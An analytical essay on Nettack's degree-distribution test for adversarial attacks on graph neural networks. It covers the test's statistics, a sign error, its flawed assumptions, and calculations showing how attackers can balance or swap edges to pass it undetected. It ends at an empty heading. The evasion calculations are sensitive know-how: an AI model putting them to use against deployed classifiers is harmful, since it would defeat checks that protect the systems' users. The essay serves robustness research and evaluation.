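To keep the attack unnoticeable, Nettack begins each round by discarding the edge flips that would move the degree distribution too far from that of the original graph. It then scores only the remaining flips. Anyone can judge whether a change to an image is noticeable by looking at it. Zügner and colleagues argue that this is harder to judge for a graph because edges can't change by tiny amounts and nobody can check a large graph by eye.

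The budget already limits the number of changes, but "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data", which introduced Nettack, argues that this might not be enough. Some targets need a large budget, and the altered graph should still look realistic after the attacker has used all of it. Nettack therefore accepts only changes that preserve certain properties of the original graph. For the structure, it preserves the degree distribution, which the paper considers a graph's most prominent characteristic because networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart.

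A very different degree distribution would reveal the attack, but keeping it similar doesn't prevent someone from detecting the attack through another property. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists later tests by Hussain and colleagues on how densely each node's neighbours link to one another, and by Chen and colleagues on homophily. Comparing degrees also doesn't show whether the target still belongs to its original class after the attack.

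### How the test works

In many networks, most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. A common model for this is a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ (the number of links) is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly nodes become rarer as their degree increases. With $\alpha=2.5$, nodes with 10 links are about 5.7 times as common as nodes with 20.

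Nettack uses a test that Bessi (2015) proposed in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* to check whether two samples of whole numbers could come from the same power law. The usual way to compare two samples is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Bessi avoided it because it assumes continuous data, and ties among whole numbers make its p-values only approximate.

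Nettack compares the degrees in the original graph with the degrees in the altered one. It counts only nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links, because a power law usually describes only the larger values. GreatX, an open-source library that reimplements the attack, sets $d_{\min}=2$, so papers with a single link don't count. Let $n$ be the number of nodes that count and $d_i$ their degrees. The estimate of the exponent is

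$$\alpha\approx1+n\left[\sum_{i}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1},$$

and the log-likelihood, which measures how well that exponent explains the degrees, is

$$l=n\ln\alpha+n\,\alpha\ln d_{\min}-(\alpha+1)\sum_i\ln d_i.$$

Nettack calculates both for the original degrees, for the altered degrees and for the two lists pooled into one. In the pooled list, a node that counts in both graphs appears twice, once with its old degree and once with its new one. The test statistic is

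$$\Lambda=-2\,l_{\text{pooled}}+2\left(l_{\text{original}}+l_{\text{altered}}\right).$$

$\Lambda$ is zero if one power-law exponent fits the degrees of the original and modified graphs as well as two separate exponents do, and it grows as the two lists of degrees become less alike. Nettack allows a flip only if the resulting graph would have $\Lambda<\tau\approx0.004$. It always compares that graph with the original, not with the graph from the previous round, so the attacker can't get around the limit by shifting the distribution a little at a time.

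### An example with 1,000 nodes

Suppose a network has 400 nodes with one link, 300 with two, 200 with four and 100 with eight. With $d_{\min}=2$, only the 600 nodes with at least two links count, and the estimated power-law exponent is 2.334. If an attacker adds an edge between a node with two links and a node with four, their degrees become three and five, and the estimated exponent falls to 2.332. The log-likelihoods are about −831.71 for the original degrees, −833.77 for the altered ones and −1,665.48 for the two sets pooled. The first two add up to almost exactly the third, so the test statistic is small ($\Lambda\approx0.0009$) and the test allows the edge.

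A second edge of the same kind, between two other nodes, raises $\Lambda$ to about 0.0037, which still passes. A third would raise it to 0.0083 and fails. The statistic roughly quadruples when the number of edges doubles, and the reason is visible in the formulas. Each log-likelihood equals $n$ times a quantity that depends on the degrees only through their average logarithm, $m=\frac1n\sum_i\ln d_i$. For small changes this gives

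$$\Lambda\approx\tfrac12\,n\,k\,(m'-m)^2,$$

where $m'$ is the average after the attack and $k$ is a number that depends on the exponent (about 2.8 here).

So the test depends on the average log-degree of the counted nodes rather than the number of edges. After the first two edges, the attacker could still link a two-link node to a one-link node. That would lower $\Lambda$ slightly, to about 0.0034, because the one-link node would gain a second link and enter the count at the lowest value, bringing the average back down.

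### Why the critical p-value is 0.95

Bessi notes that if two large samples come independently from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It has one because the separate fits estimate two exponents and the pooled fit estimates one. A researcher would normally conclude that the samples differ if the p-value were below 0.05, which corresponds to $\Lambda$ above 3.84. When both samples come from the same power law, this threshold produces a false alarm, or type I error, in one of every 20 comparisons.

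Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about type II errors, in which the test misses manipulated data, than about false alarms. The type II error rate is hard to calculate, but accepting more false alarms generally reduces it. They therefore set the critical p-value to 0.95, so that the test would flag 95% of pairs of samples that really do come from the same power law, and the inspector could then investigate further. They conclude that if an altered graph passes even this test, the change in its degree distribution is unnoticeable.

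The threshold is 0.004 because a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom is below 0.0039 only 5% of the time. This is almost 1,000 times lower than the conventional 3.84. Since $\Lambda$ grows with the square of the shift in average log-degree, the attacker may shift that average about 1/31 as far. In the 1,000-node example, the stricter threshold allows two edges of the kind described above, while the conventional one would allow nearly 70, about 5% of all edges in the network.

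The direction of this argument is right, since a lower threshold can only make the attacker's job harder. But the choice of 0.95 is still a judgement, because the reasoning about errors applies equally well to 0.9 or 0.99. Zügner and colleagues also didn't measure how often human or automatic inspectors would notice an attack at any of these levels.

### Testing thousands of flips quickly

Nettack has to run this test on every possible flip in every round. A flip changes only two degrees, so refitting the power law from the full list of degrees each time would be wasteful. Theorem 5.2 of the Nettack paper shows that Nettack can instead update two stored numbers, the count $n$ and the sum of log-degrees $R=\sum_i\ln d_i$.

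Suppose the flip concerns nodes $u$ and $v$. Let $x$ be $+1$ if it adds an edge and $-1$ if it deletes one. Write $[\,\cdot\,]$ for a bracket that equals 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R'=R-\sum_{w\in\{u,v\}}[d_w\ge d_{\min}]\ln d_w+\sum_{w\in\{u,v\}}[d_w+x\ge d_{\min}]\ln(d_w+x).$$

The count $n$ changes only if an endpoint of the edited edge crosses the cut-off. For $d_{\min}=2$, an insertion adds one to $n$ for each endpoint that had one link, and a deletion subtracts one for each endpoint that had exactly two. Nettack computes the altered graph's exponent and log-likelihood from the updated count $n'$ and sum $R'$. For the pooled list, it adds the original graph's count and sum to these values.

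The first edge in the example leaves $n$ at 600 and raises $R$ by $\ln\frac32+\ln\frac54\approx0.629$. The remaining calculation takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the graph has 1,000 nodes or a million.

### The sign error

The log-likelihood formula above has a minus sign before its last term, where the published version of Nettack had a plus sign for more than three years.

The mistake seems to go back to Bessi. His likelihood function contains the product of the terms $1/x_i^{\alpha+1}$, so the log-likelihood should contain $-(\alpha+1)\sum\ln x_i$, but the next line has a plus sign. Bessi's results suggest that this was only a typing error. In one example, he reported $\Lambda=149.49$ for two samples of 100,000 numbers with fitted exponents of 2.003 and 2.051. If these exponents are exact maximum-likelihood fits, the formula gives 149.5 with the minus sign and about 38 with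 the plus.

Zügner and colleagues printed the plus in their 2018 conference paper, both in the definition of the log-likelihood and in Theorem 5.2. In December 2021 they corrected the definition in a new version of the paper and also fixed their code. Zügner and colleagues record this in a short erratum on the project's web page. (The erratum gives the affected bracket as $\alpha-1$, although the formula has $\alpha+1$.)

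With $d_{\min}=2$, the mistaken plus sign makes $\Lambda$ too large, so the test is stricter. For estimated exponents between 2 and 3, the same small change to the degrees gets a score about 2.2 to 2.6 times as high. In the 1,000-node example, the first edge would score 0.0022 and still pass, but the second would score 0.0088 and fail. Attacks from before the correction were therefore held to a tighter limit than intended, and their success rates are, if anything, slightly lower than the intended rule would allow.

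This was partly luck. With $d_{\min}=1$, the wrong sign would have made $\Lambda$ negative for any exponent above about 1.3, so every small change would have passed the test.

The plus sign remains in software that other researchers use. DeepRobust, a widely used library of attacks and defences, includes a general degree filter with the threshold of 0.004, and the source code in its online documentation still had the plus sign in June 2026. The library's separate Nettack module may use a different sign. GreatX has both signs in one file, with a minus in the filter for NumPy arrays and a plus in the filter for PyTorch tensors. Its Nettack attack imports the NumPy filter, so it uses the correct formula. Two attacks described as applying "the Nettack degree constraint" can therefore have limits that differ by a factor of more than two, and a comparison between them should state which sign each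 one used.

### Two meanings of the same exponent

The correction left some problems. The two weaknesses described here and under the next heading come from working through the formulas, not from a published evaluation.

The estimate of $\alpha$ and the log-likelihood use the symbol in different ways. The estimate comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, who define a power law as proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Their continuous version has the density

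$$p(x)=\frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

Nettack's log-likelihood assumes a density proportional to $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$, but its estimate of $\alpha$ assumes one proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Both conventions are common, and either would work if the test used it throughout. Because Nettack mixes them, it might estimate an exponent of 2.33 and then calculate the likelihood of the degrees with an exponent of 3.33. The result is not a maximized likelihood, so strictly speaking $\Lambda$ is not a likelihood-ratio statistic, and the chi-squared distribution doesn't apply exactly.

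The practical effect is small. To match the estimate, a consistent formula would replace $\alpha$ with $\alpha-1$ throughout the log-likelihood and use $d_{\min}-\frac12$ as the cut-off. In the 1,000-node example, the first edge would then score 0.0006 instead of 0.0009, the second edge would still pass, and the third would still fail. For two large independent samples from a power law with exponent 2.5 and $d_{\min}=2$, Nettack's $\Lambda$ averages about 1.27, compared with 1 for the chi-squared distribution. The threshold would flag about 95.6% of such pairs instead of 95%.

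The exponent estimate is also rough when $d_{\min}$ is so low, because the formula treats whole numbers as rounded continuous values. Clauset and colleagues found it accurate to about 1% only when the cut-off was about 6 or more. With a cut-off of 2 and a true exponent of 2.5, the estimate converges to about 2.37 as the amount of data grows. The same bias affects all three fits, so most of it cancels in $\Lambda$, but it would matter more to someone reporting the exponent.

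### An edited copy is not a second sample

A more serious problem is that the chi-squared distribution describes how much two samples differ by chance when they are drawn independently from the same source, and Nettack's two degree lists are not independent. The altered graph is the original with a few edits, so all but a handful of nodes have the same degree in both lists. The difference between the lists depends entirely on which edges the attacker flips, not on chance.

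The test assumes two independent samples, but here one set of degrees is an edited copy of the other. Two separate sets of 600 degrees drawn from the example's distribution would typically differ by around 0.03 in average log-degree, whereas one added edge shifts the average by 0.001. A copy with a few edits will therefore be far more similar to the original than a new sample would, so a high p-value is not evidence that the edits are harmless or hard to find. A p-value just under 0.95 is also not a sign of tampering.

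Even the degrees within one graph aren't independent, since every edge adds one to the degrees of two nodes. Tests of this kind usually ignore this dependence. Broido and Clauset, in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), explicitly state that their likelihood-ratio tests assume independence.

The constraint still limits how far the attacker may shift the graph's degree distribution. This limit is reasonable, and 0.004 is a tight one in the example. But the 95% doesn't describe how often anyone would detect the attack, and the argument about type I and type II errors can't supply that number, because it relies on error rates for independent samples.

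It is also unclear who would run the test. Calculating $\Lambda$ requires the original degrees, so an inspector who has only the altered graph can't do it. An inspector who has the original graph doesn't need $\Lambda$, because comparing the two graphs edge by edge reveals every change. Gosch and colleagues raised the same difficulty about defenders who keep a clean copy. The test suits an inspector who kept a record of the degree distribution, perhaps from an old report about the network, but not the network itself. Such people may exist, but Nettack's threat model doesn't include them.

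### Networks that don't follow a power law

Zügner and colleagues say only that degree distributions often resemble a power law, and researchers dispute how often they do. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 real data sets, from various fields, that people had conjectured to follow power laws. Some were consistent with one, and for others they could rule it out. They also warn that fitting an exponent doesn't show whether a power law suits the data. Broido and Clauset later concluded that networks with power-law degrees are rare. Jerez-Lillo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Power Law*, found that the goodness-of-fit test behind many such rejections doesn't keep to its stated error rate. With a test that does, they retained the power law for many networks that the older test had rejected.

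Part of the dispute is about what counts as a power law. The best-known model that produces one is preferential attachment, in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. But as *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) points out, even this model doesn't give a pure power law. The share of nodes with degree $k$ is $4/\big(k(k+1)(k+2)\big)$, which approaches $4/k^3$ only for large $k$. The difference is clear at the low degrees that Nettack includes. Among nodes with at least two links, 50% have exactly two in this model, compared with 62% under a pure power law with exponent 3.

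Nettack never checks whether the original graph fits a power law, and with $d_{\min}=2$ it applies the model to almost the whole range of degrees. If the fit is poor, $\Lambda$ still limits the shift in average log-degree, but it can completely miss other changes to the distribution. For example, suppose the network of 1,000 nodes is rewired so that 100 of the 200 four-link nodes have two links and the other 100 have eight. Then 600 nodes still have at least two links, and the sum of log-degrees is unchanged because $2\times8=4\times4$. $\Lambda$ is therefore exactly zero, even though no node has four links any more. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would measure a difference because it compares the whole distributions.

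Nettack's budget of a few edges per target is too small to rewire a network on that scale, so this blind spot is mostly theoretical for the original attack. It matters more for attacks on overall accuracy, such as Metattack, where Zügner and Günnemann applied the same kind of degree test but the budget can run to hundreds of edges.

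## How much does the degree test restrict the attacker?

The degree test barely restricts small attacks on a single node. In the published comparisons, attacks that had to pass it still succeeded. The test limits only the net shift in the graph's average log-degree, and an attacker can keep that shift small by balancing changes that raise the average with changes that lower it. It does block attacks that only add edges between low-degree nodes, especially in small graphs.

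### What attacks lose under the test

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on Cora-ML with and without its constraints, making up to 100 changes per target. They report that both direct and influencer attacks still succeeded under the constraints. The comparison is limited because they measured the surrogate's loss rather than the errors of a retrained GCN. They also switched off the word co-occurrence test together with the degree test, so the results don't isolate the effect of either.

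A second plot in the same paper shows the test statistic $\Lambda$ over 200 structural changes. Without the constraint, $\Lambda$ climbed to about 0.5, roughly 125 times the limit of 0.004. The paper presents this as evidence that the constraint is necessary, but a $\Lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.48. An inspector using the usual 5% level would have found nothing odd after 200 unconstrained changes, more than 25 times the budget for a typical target. The correct $\Lambda$ may be even lower, because the 2018 experiments probably used the formula with the sign error that Zügner and colleagues corrected in 2021, and that error inflates $\Lambda$.

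Zügner and Günnemann repeated the comparison for Metattack. On CiteSeer, with the degree test applied, a GCN's error rate rose from 28.5% on the clean graph to 29.2% with 1% of edges changed, 34.6% with 5% and 38.6% with 10%. They also plotted the attack without the test and concluded that the constraint doesn't significantly limit the damage. The plot covers one dataset and one model, and the paper gives no figures for the unconstrained curve. Both versions of the attack also had to leave every node with at least one edge.

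More recent experiments had the attacker minimise the test score. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* used PGD, which attacks overall accuracy and, like PR-BCD, works with flip probabilities. For a budget of $\Delta$ edges on Cora, the researchers had PGD propose $4\Delta$ edges, then added $\Delta$ of these one at a time, each time choosing the edge that kept the score lowest. They did this for four measures: Nettack's likelihood-ratio test and three Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, on degrees, clustering and homophily.

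The scores fell by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy. Under the likelihood-ratio test it became slightly stronger, perhaps by chance. With this kind of selection, an attacker had to change more than 10% of the edges before any of the four measures reached significance at the 5% level. That level is far more lenient than Nettack's threshold of 0.004, so we can't infer from this result how many edges an attacker could change under Nettack's threshold.

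### How many edges fit under the limit

The estimate that follows is a calculation, not a published measurement. It starts from the earlier approximation $\Lambda\approx\frac12nk(m'-m)^2$, in which the average log-degree of the $n$ counted nodes moves from $m$ to $m'$. Write $S=n(m'-m)$ for the net shift in the sum of log-degrees. Then $\Lambda\approx kS^2/2n$, and the condition $\Lambda<0.004$ becomes

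$$|S|<\sqrt{\frac{0.008\,n}{k}}.$$

The room for changes therefore grows with the square root of the number of nodes. Suppose that 2,200 nodes have at least two links and that their average log-degree is 1.4 (a typical degree of about four), which are round numbers for a graph about the size of Cora-ML. The constant $k$ is then about 1.34, and the attacker may shift the sum by about 3.6 in either direction.

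The change in the sum $S$ from adding one link depends on the degrees of its two endpoints. If a target with five links gains a sixth, its log-degree rises by $\ln\frac65\approx0.18$. A partner going from two links to three adds $\ln\frac32\approx0.41$. A partner that had only one link enters the count and changes $S$ by $\ln2-1.4\approx-0.71$.

| Links of the new partner before the insertion | Partner's effect on $S$ | Insertions that fit for a five-link target, if all partners are of this kind |
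|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 | 6 |
| 2 | +0.41 | 6 |
| 5 | +0.18 | 12 |
| 10 | +0.10 | 20 |

The usual budget for a target with five links is seven changes. Linking it to seven papers with two links each would bring $\Lambda$ to about 0.0042, so the test blocks only the last insertion. (With the sign error, the room shrinks to about 2.4 and only four insertions fit.) The attacker can avoid even this restriction by linking the target to four papers with two links and three with one, which gives a shift of 0.38 and a $\Lambda$ of about 0.00004. Nettack's surrogate already gives higher scores to partners in thinly connected parts of the graph, so these candidates are likely to be near the top of its list.

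In a small graph, the test restricts attacks on well-connected targets more. A target with 20 links has a budget of 22 edge changes, but only eight insertions to papers with two links pass the test. To use the full budget, the attacker has to link the target to papers with different numbers of links or delete some edges too.

In a graph with 100 times as many nodes and the same average log-degree, the sum of log-degrees can change ten times as much, by about 36, without failing the test. The target with five links could then gain links to around 80 nodes that have two links each. The attacker's budget of seven doesn't grow with the graph, so the degree test hardly restricts an attack on a typical node in a large graph.

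Attacks on overall accuracy differ because their budget grows with the graph. In a graph 100 times as large, the budget is 100 times as large, but the total shift in log-degree that the test allows is only ten times as large, so the effects of the changes have to cancel more exactly. Even in CiteSeer, a budget of 10% of the edges allows about 376 changes, while inserting a handful of edges between nodes of degree two would use up the allowed shift. Metattack made hundreds of changes under the test, so their effects on the average log-degree must have nearly cancelled out.

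### Applying the test to the five-node example

The earlier example left out the degree test. With $d_{\min}=2$, the test counts three nodes in the clean graph, $t$, $a$ and $b$, with two links each. Nettack's first choice was to add the edge $t$–$w$. That gives $t$ three links and brings $w$ into the count with two. The log-likelihoods are 2.417 for the original degrees, 0.465 for the altered ones and 2.679 for the pooled list, so

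$$\Lambda=2\,(2.417+0.465-2.679)\approx0.41.$$

This is about 100 times the limit, so the test would reject the insertion. But the four changes together produce a graph with exactly the original degree counts, three nodes with two links and two nodes with one, so its $\Lambda$ is zero. The attack fails the test only because Nettack checks the graph after every change, and the intermediate graphs have different degree counts from the original.

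When we rerun the greedy search with the test switched on, the test rejects both insertions in the first round, which leaves the two deletions. Deleting $t$–$a$ reduces $t$ and $a$ to one link each, so the test no longer counts them. It still counts only $b$, which has two links, so the average log-degree stays at $\ln2$ and $\Lambda$ is zero. The search can then add $t$–$w$, because a second link no longer takes $t$ above its original degree.

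| Change | Without the test | Loss | $\Lambda$ | With the test | Loss | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add $t$–$w$ | −0.555 | 0.41 | delete $t$–$a$ | −0.924 | 0 |
| 2 | add $t$–$x$ | −0.307 | 0.71 | add $t$–$w$ | −0.333 | 0 |
| 3 | delete $t$–$a$ | −0.070 | 0.41 | delete $t$–$b$ | +0.090 | 0 |
| 4 | delete $t$–$b$ | +0.333 | 0 | add $t$–$x$ | +0.333 | 0 |

Both searches end with the same graph, but the search under the test flips the target one change earlier. The test rules out insertions that the greedy search would otherwise choose, and so leads the search to the three-change solution that it missed without the test. This is an accident of the tiny graph, and there is no reason to expect the constraint to help attackers in general. But it shows that the test can reject an edge without protecting the target, since another order of changes may do as much damage.

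### Replacing neighbours instead of adding them

The example works because each deletion offsets an insertion. Suppose the attacker deletes the target's link to a neighbour with $d$ links and links the target to a new partner with $d-1$ links. The target's degree stays the same, the old neighbour now has $d-1$ links, and the new one has $d$. Every count in the degree distribution is therefore unchanged, and no test based on that distribution, however strict, can detect the swap. If the degrees don't match exactly, the distribution usually shifts only slightly.

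A swap uses two changes and an insertion uses one, so insertions bring in more new neighbours when the budget is one or two changes. With the usual budget of the target's degree plus two, swaps do just as well by a simple measure, the share of neighbours that are new. For example, a target with five links has a budget of seven. Seven insertions make seven of its 12 neighbours new, while three swaps and one insertion make four of its six neighbours new. This measure ignores the neighbours' different weights, so it is only a guide to the damage.

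*Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019) introduced ReWatt, an early attack that makes paired changes. It uses reinforcement learning to choose rewiring operations instead of separate additions and deletions. Rewiring keeps the number of nodes and edges fixed, so the average degree stays the same, but the degree distribution can still change.

A newer attack, *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), preserves the target's degree exactly. It attacks heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and links, such as a film database in which films link to actors and directors. Each operation deletes one of the target's links and adds another of the same type, so a film with three actors and one director still has that many of each afterwards.

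Their attacker knows much less than Nettack's. It sees the target's links, the target's true label, and the features of the target, its neighbours and a limited pool of possible new partners. It never sees the outputs of the model it attacks. It trains one surrogate on the combined neighbourhoods of all the targets and uses the surrogate's gradients to choose the swaps. The surrogate's training data include the true label of every target, and the targets make up 10% of the nodes of the type under attack.

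The experiments covered five models on three datasets, where the targets were papers (ACM), authors (DBLP) and films (IMDB). The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five models. A success is a target that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

| Dataset | One swap | Two swaps | Three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 23.5–39.3% | 54.0–68.5% | 74.2–84.3% |
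| DBLP | 38.2–57.8% | 58.0–69.8% | 66.5–72.8% |
| IMDB | 41.7–49.8% | 48.2–60.8% | 53.8–69.5% |

Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 settings, against three attacks that could make the same number of edge changes without preserving degrees. The clearest exception was one model on ACM, where a rival attack reached 95.2% with six separate changes and Blackknife reached 75.5% with three swaps. These results show that an attack can work well without changing its target's degree. They don't show how much the pairing rule reduces the success rate, because the attacks also used different surrogates and search methods, and Gao and colleagues didn't test Blackknife without the rule.

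Blackknife would not necessarily pass Nettack's test either. It preserves the target's degree, but the old neighbour loses a link and the new one gains one. The paper's degree plots cover only the attacked nodes. Blackknife is also an evasion attack, not a poisoning attack.

Its results also suggest how much a defender can still notice when degrees match. The researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise attacked neighbourhoods by their structure. This detector cut Blackknife's success rate on one of the five models, with three swaps, from 84.3% to 64.7% on ACM, from 69.0% to 51.0% on DBLP and from 63.0% to 44.8% on IMDB. Most of the successful attacks still got through, even though Blackknife had less of an advantage than these numbers imply, since it trains against its own classifier and not the one used in this test.

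### Should attacks have to pass the test?

Many researchers leave the constraint out. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) found that most existing attacks ignored it, and argued that attackers should face more constraints of this kind. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, took the opposite view. They attacked seven defences and limited the attacker only by the number of changed edges. They gave three reasons for dropping the degree test:

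1. The degree distribution is only one property, chosen arbitrarily, by which two graphs can differ.
2. It describes the whole graph, and its relationship to the class of an individual node is unclear.
3. Metattack loses almost nothing under the test, because an attack that takes the test into account can easily get round it.

They conclude that enforcing the constraint would amount to adding a weak defence. They also wanted their results to be comparable with the many studies that use only a budget.

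The first reason is correct, but it is as much a reason to add tests as to drop this one. The second is more serious for an attack on a single node, which changes the degrees of perhaps eight nodes out of thousands. The third rests on the CiteSeer plot, which is weak evidence alone, but the later experiments on Cora also support it, as does the calculation above for any attacker who balances the changes. The third reason holds less well for an attacker who only adds edges to a well-connected target in a small graph.

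Zügner and Günnemann drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot. They argue that because the test weakens the attack so little, researchers should always enforce it to keep the altered graph closer to the original.

The test does rule out large, careless changes. Suppose a spammer links a paper with five citations to 50 papers that have five links each, in the graph with 2,200 counted nodes. The shift is then about 11.5 and $\Lambda$ is about 0.04, ten times the limit. An attack that adds hundreds of random edges would usually fail as well. But only the budget prevents an attacker from linking the same paper to 100 others, since the attacker could pass the test by choosing 60 partners with two links and 40 with one link and alternating between them.

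Whether to apply the test therefore depends on the purpose of the experiment. Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted to know whether defences survive the strongest attack within a budget, so leaving the test out is the cautious option. A defence that withstands every attack within the budget also withstands the ones that pass the test. However, a defence that fails against some attack within the budget might fail only under changes that the test would reject. A study that omits the test can address this by reporting $\Lambda$ for each altered graph next to the success rate.

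## Does an unchanged degree distribution mean that a node's true class is unchanged?

No, because an attacker can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree, and the rewiring can change which class the evidence supports for a node. In simulated graphs, an attacker with a budget as large as Nettack's can change the best-supported class of nearly every target unless the node features are very informative. When this happens, a model is right to change its prediction.

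### What unnoticeability stands in for

An adversarial example must change the model's prediction without changing the correct label. Nobody can check by eye whether an edited paper in a large network still belongs to its original class, so unnoticeability serves as a proxy for an unchanged label. Nettack enforces it through the budget, the degree test and the word test.

But the degree test compares whole graphs, while the question here is about the true class of one node. In the five-node example, the finished attack had $\Lambda = 0$, yet all of the target's links went to nodes of the other class. If links are good evidence of class in that graph, the surrogate's new prediction may well be correct.

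A node's semantic content is the class that the graph and features indicate for it, regardless of what a model predicts. The question is whether preserving the degree distribution also preserves semantic content.

### Swapping links without changing any degree

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) gives a short argument that an unchanged degree distribution doesn't mean that a node's true class is unchanged. Replacing the links $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$ with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$ removes one link from each of the four nodes and adds one, so every degree stays the same. If $i$ and $j$ are in class 0 and $u$ and $v$ are in class 1, both new links join different classes.

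Suppose a network has 100 links inside class 0, 100 inside class 1 and 50 between the classes, so that 80% of its links join nodes of the same class. Each swap turns two same-class links, one from each class, into two mixed links. The attacker has to skip any swap that would duplicate an existing link. After 50 swaps the share of same-class links is 40%, and after 100 it is zero. The graph has gone from strongly homophilic to completely heterophilic with its degree distribution unchanged.

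This argument is about the test, not a procedure for Nettack to follow. One swap requires four edge changes, two of which don't touch the target, so a direct attack can't perform it. A direct attacker can instead use the degree-matched replacement described earlier, which requires fewer changes.

### Simulated graphs with a known right answer

Measuring how often a small budget changes a node's true class requires a graph where the true classes are known. Gosch and colleagues generated such graphs, each with 1,000 nodes, using a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes at random, then draws its links and features according to fixed probabilities. It linked two nodes of the same class with probability $p=0.63\%$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q=0.15\%$. This gives a node about 3.2 same-class links and 0.7 others on average,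 almost the same as in the Cora citation network.

Each node has 21 features, drawn from a normal distribution centered on the mean of the node's class. $K$ is the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations. Without the links, the features give almost no information about a node's class at $K=0.1$, but they nearly determine it at $K=5$.

Because the probabilities are known, so is the best possible classifier, which picks the more likely class given everything in the graph. Let $s$ be the number of the node's same-class neighbours and $d$ the number from the other class. If the classes are of equal size, the log-odds in favour of the node's own class are

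$$F+(s-d)\,w,\qquad w=\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}\approx1.44,$$

where $F$ is the evidence from the features. Every link to a different-class node that the attacker adds lowers the total by 1.44, and so does every same-class link that the attacker deletes. Gosch and colleagues prove that these two moves are the fastest way to change the most likely class.

For each $K$, they drew ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They linked each new node to as many different-class nodes as the budget allowed and checked whether the best classifier's answer had changed. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose answer changed and the best classifier's accuracy on unaltered graphs.

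| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | 1 change | 3 changes | Budget = degree | Budget = degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

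The last column uses the budget from Nettack's main experiments. At $K=1.0$, 99.4% of targets have at least one allowed graph in which their true class is different, and at $K=3.0$, 51.7% do.

A node with $s+d$ links has a budget of $s+d+2$. If the attacker spends all of it on links to the other class, the lead of same-class neighbours falls from $s-d$ to $-2d-2$. Because of the extra two changes, the other class then always leads by at least two neighbours, and by the formula the links favour it by at least 18 to 1. At $K=1$ the features outweigh the links for fewer than 1% of nodes. At $K=3$ they do so for roughly 70% of the nodes that had no different-class neighbours before the attack, and for a smaller share of the rest.

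Nettack's own choices are only slightly less damaging to the true class than these changes, which were chosen to damage it as much as possible. When Gosch and colleagues let Nettack pick the links and use up a budget of the target's degree plus two, the true class changed for 90.1% of targets at $K=1.0$ and 50.2% at $K=3.0$. Nettack normally uses its whole budget. They switched off the degree test for this experiment because the degrees in these graphs don't follow a power law.

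### Over-robustness

If the true class can change, a model can go wrong in two ways. Gosch and colleagues define both by comparing the model with a reference classifier, here the best possible one. The model must agree with the reference on the original graph. On the altered graph there are then four cases:

| | Reference keeps its answer | Reference changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its answer** | Correct | Over-robust |
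| **Model changes its answer** | Fooled by an adversarial example | Correct |

Over-robustness means that a model keeps its prediction after the node's true class has changed. Suppose a spammer takes over a genuine account on a social network and links it to dozens of spam accounts. A model that still classifies the account as genuine is stable but wrong. In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer, so no attack can change its predictions. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary robustness test, but every altered graph in which the true class has changed would be an over-robust example.

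To measure the effect, they counted how many link changes a model withstands before its prediction flips, divided that by the node's degree and averaged over the nodes. Call this $R$. Then they counted again, including only changes up to the point where the true class changes, which gives a smaller number $R_{\text{true}}$. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R_{\text{true}}}{R}.$$

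For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the target's degree, 30.3% of what a standard test would have counted as robustness came after the node's true class had changed. For a network that ignores links, and so never reacts to changes in them, the share was 35.6%, the maximum for this attack.

The attack behind these figures links the target to the different-class nodes whose features are most similar to its own. A GCN uses only the features of these new neighbours, which look much like those of the target's own class. The best classifier also uses the neighbours' known labels, so it treats each new link as evidence for the other class. This suggests giving the model the labels too. Label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the links, had an over-robust share of 13.7%. Running it on top of the GCN's predictions cut the GCN's share from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised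 its accuracy on unaltered graphs from 71.5% to 86.1%.

The share depends heavily on the attack. Under Nettack, the share for the same GCN was 11.4% at $K=0.5$ and 0.8% at $K=2.0$. Nettack looks for links that fool the model quickly, so the prediction usually changes before the true class does, leaving little excess robustness.

### Does the degree test help?

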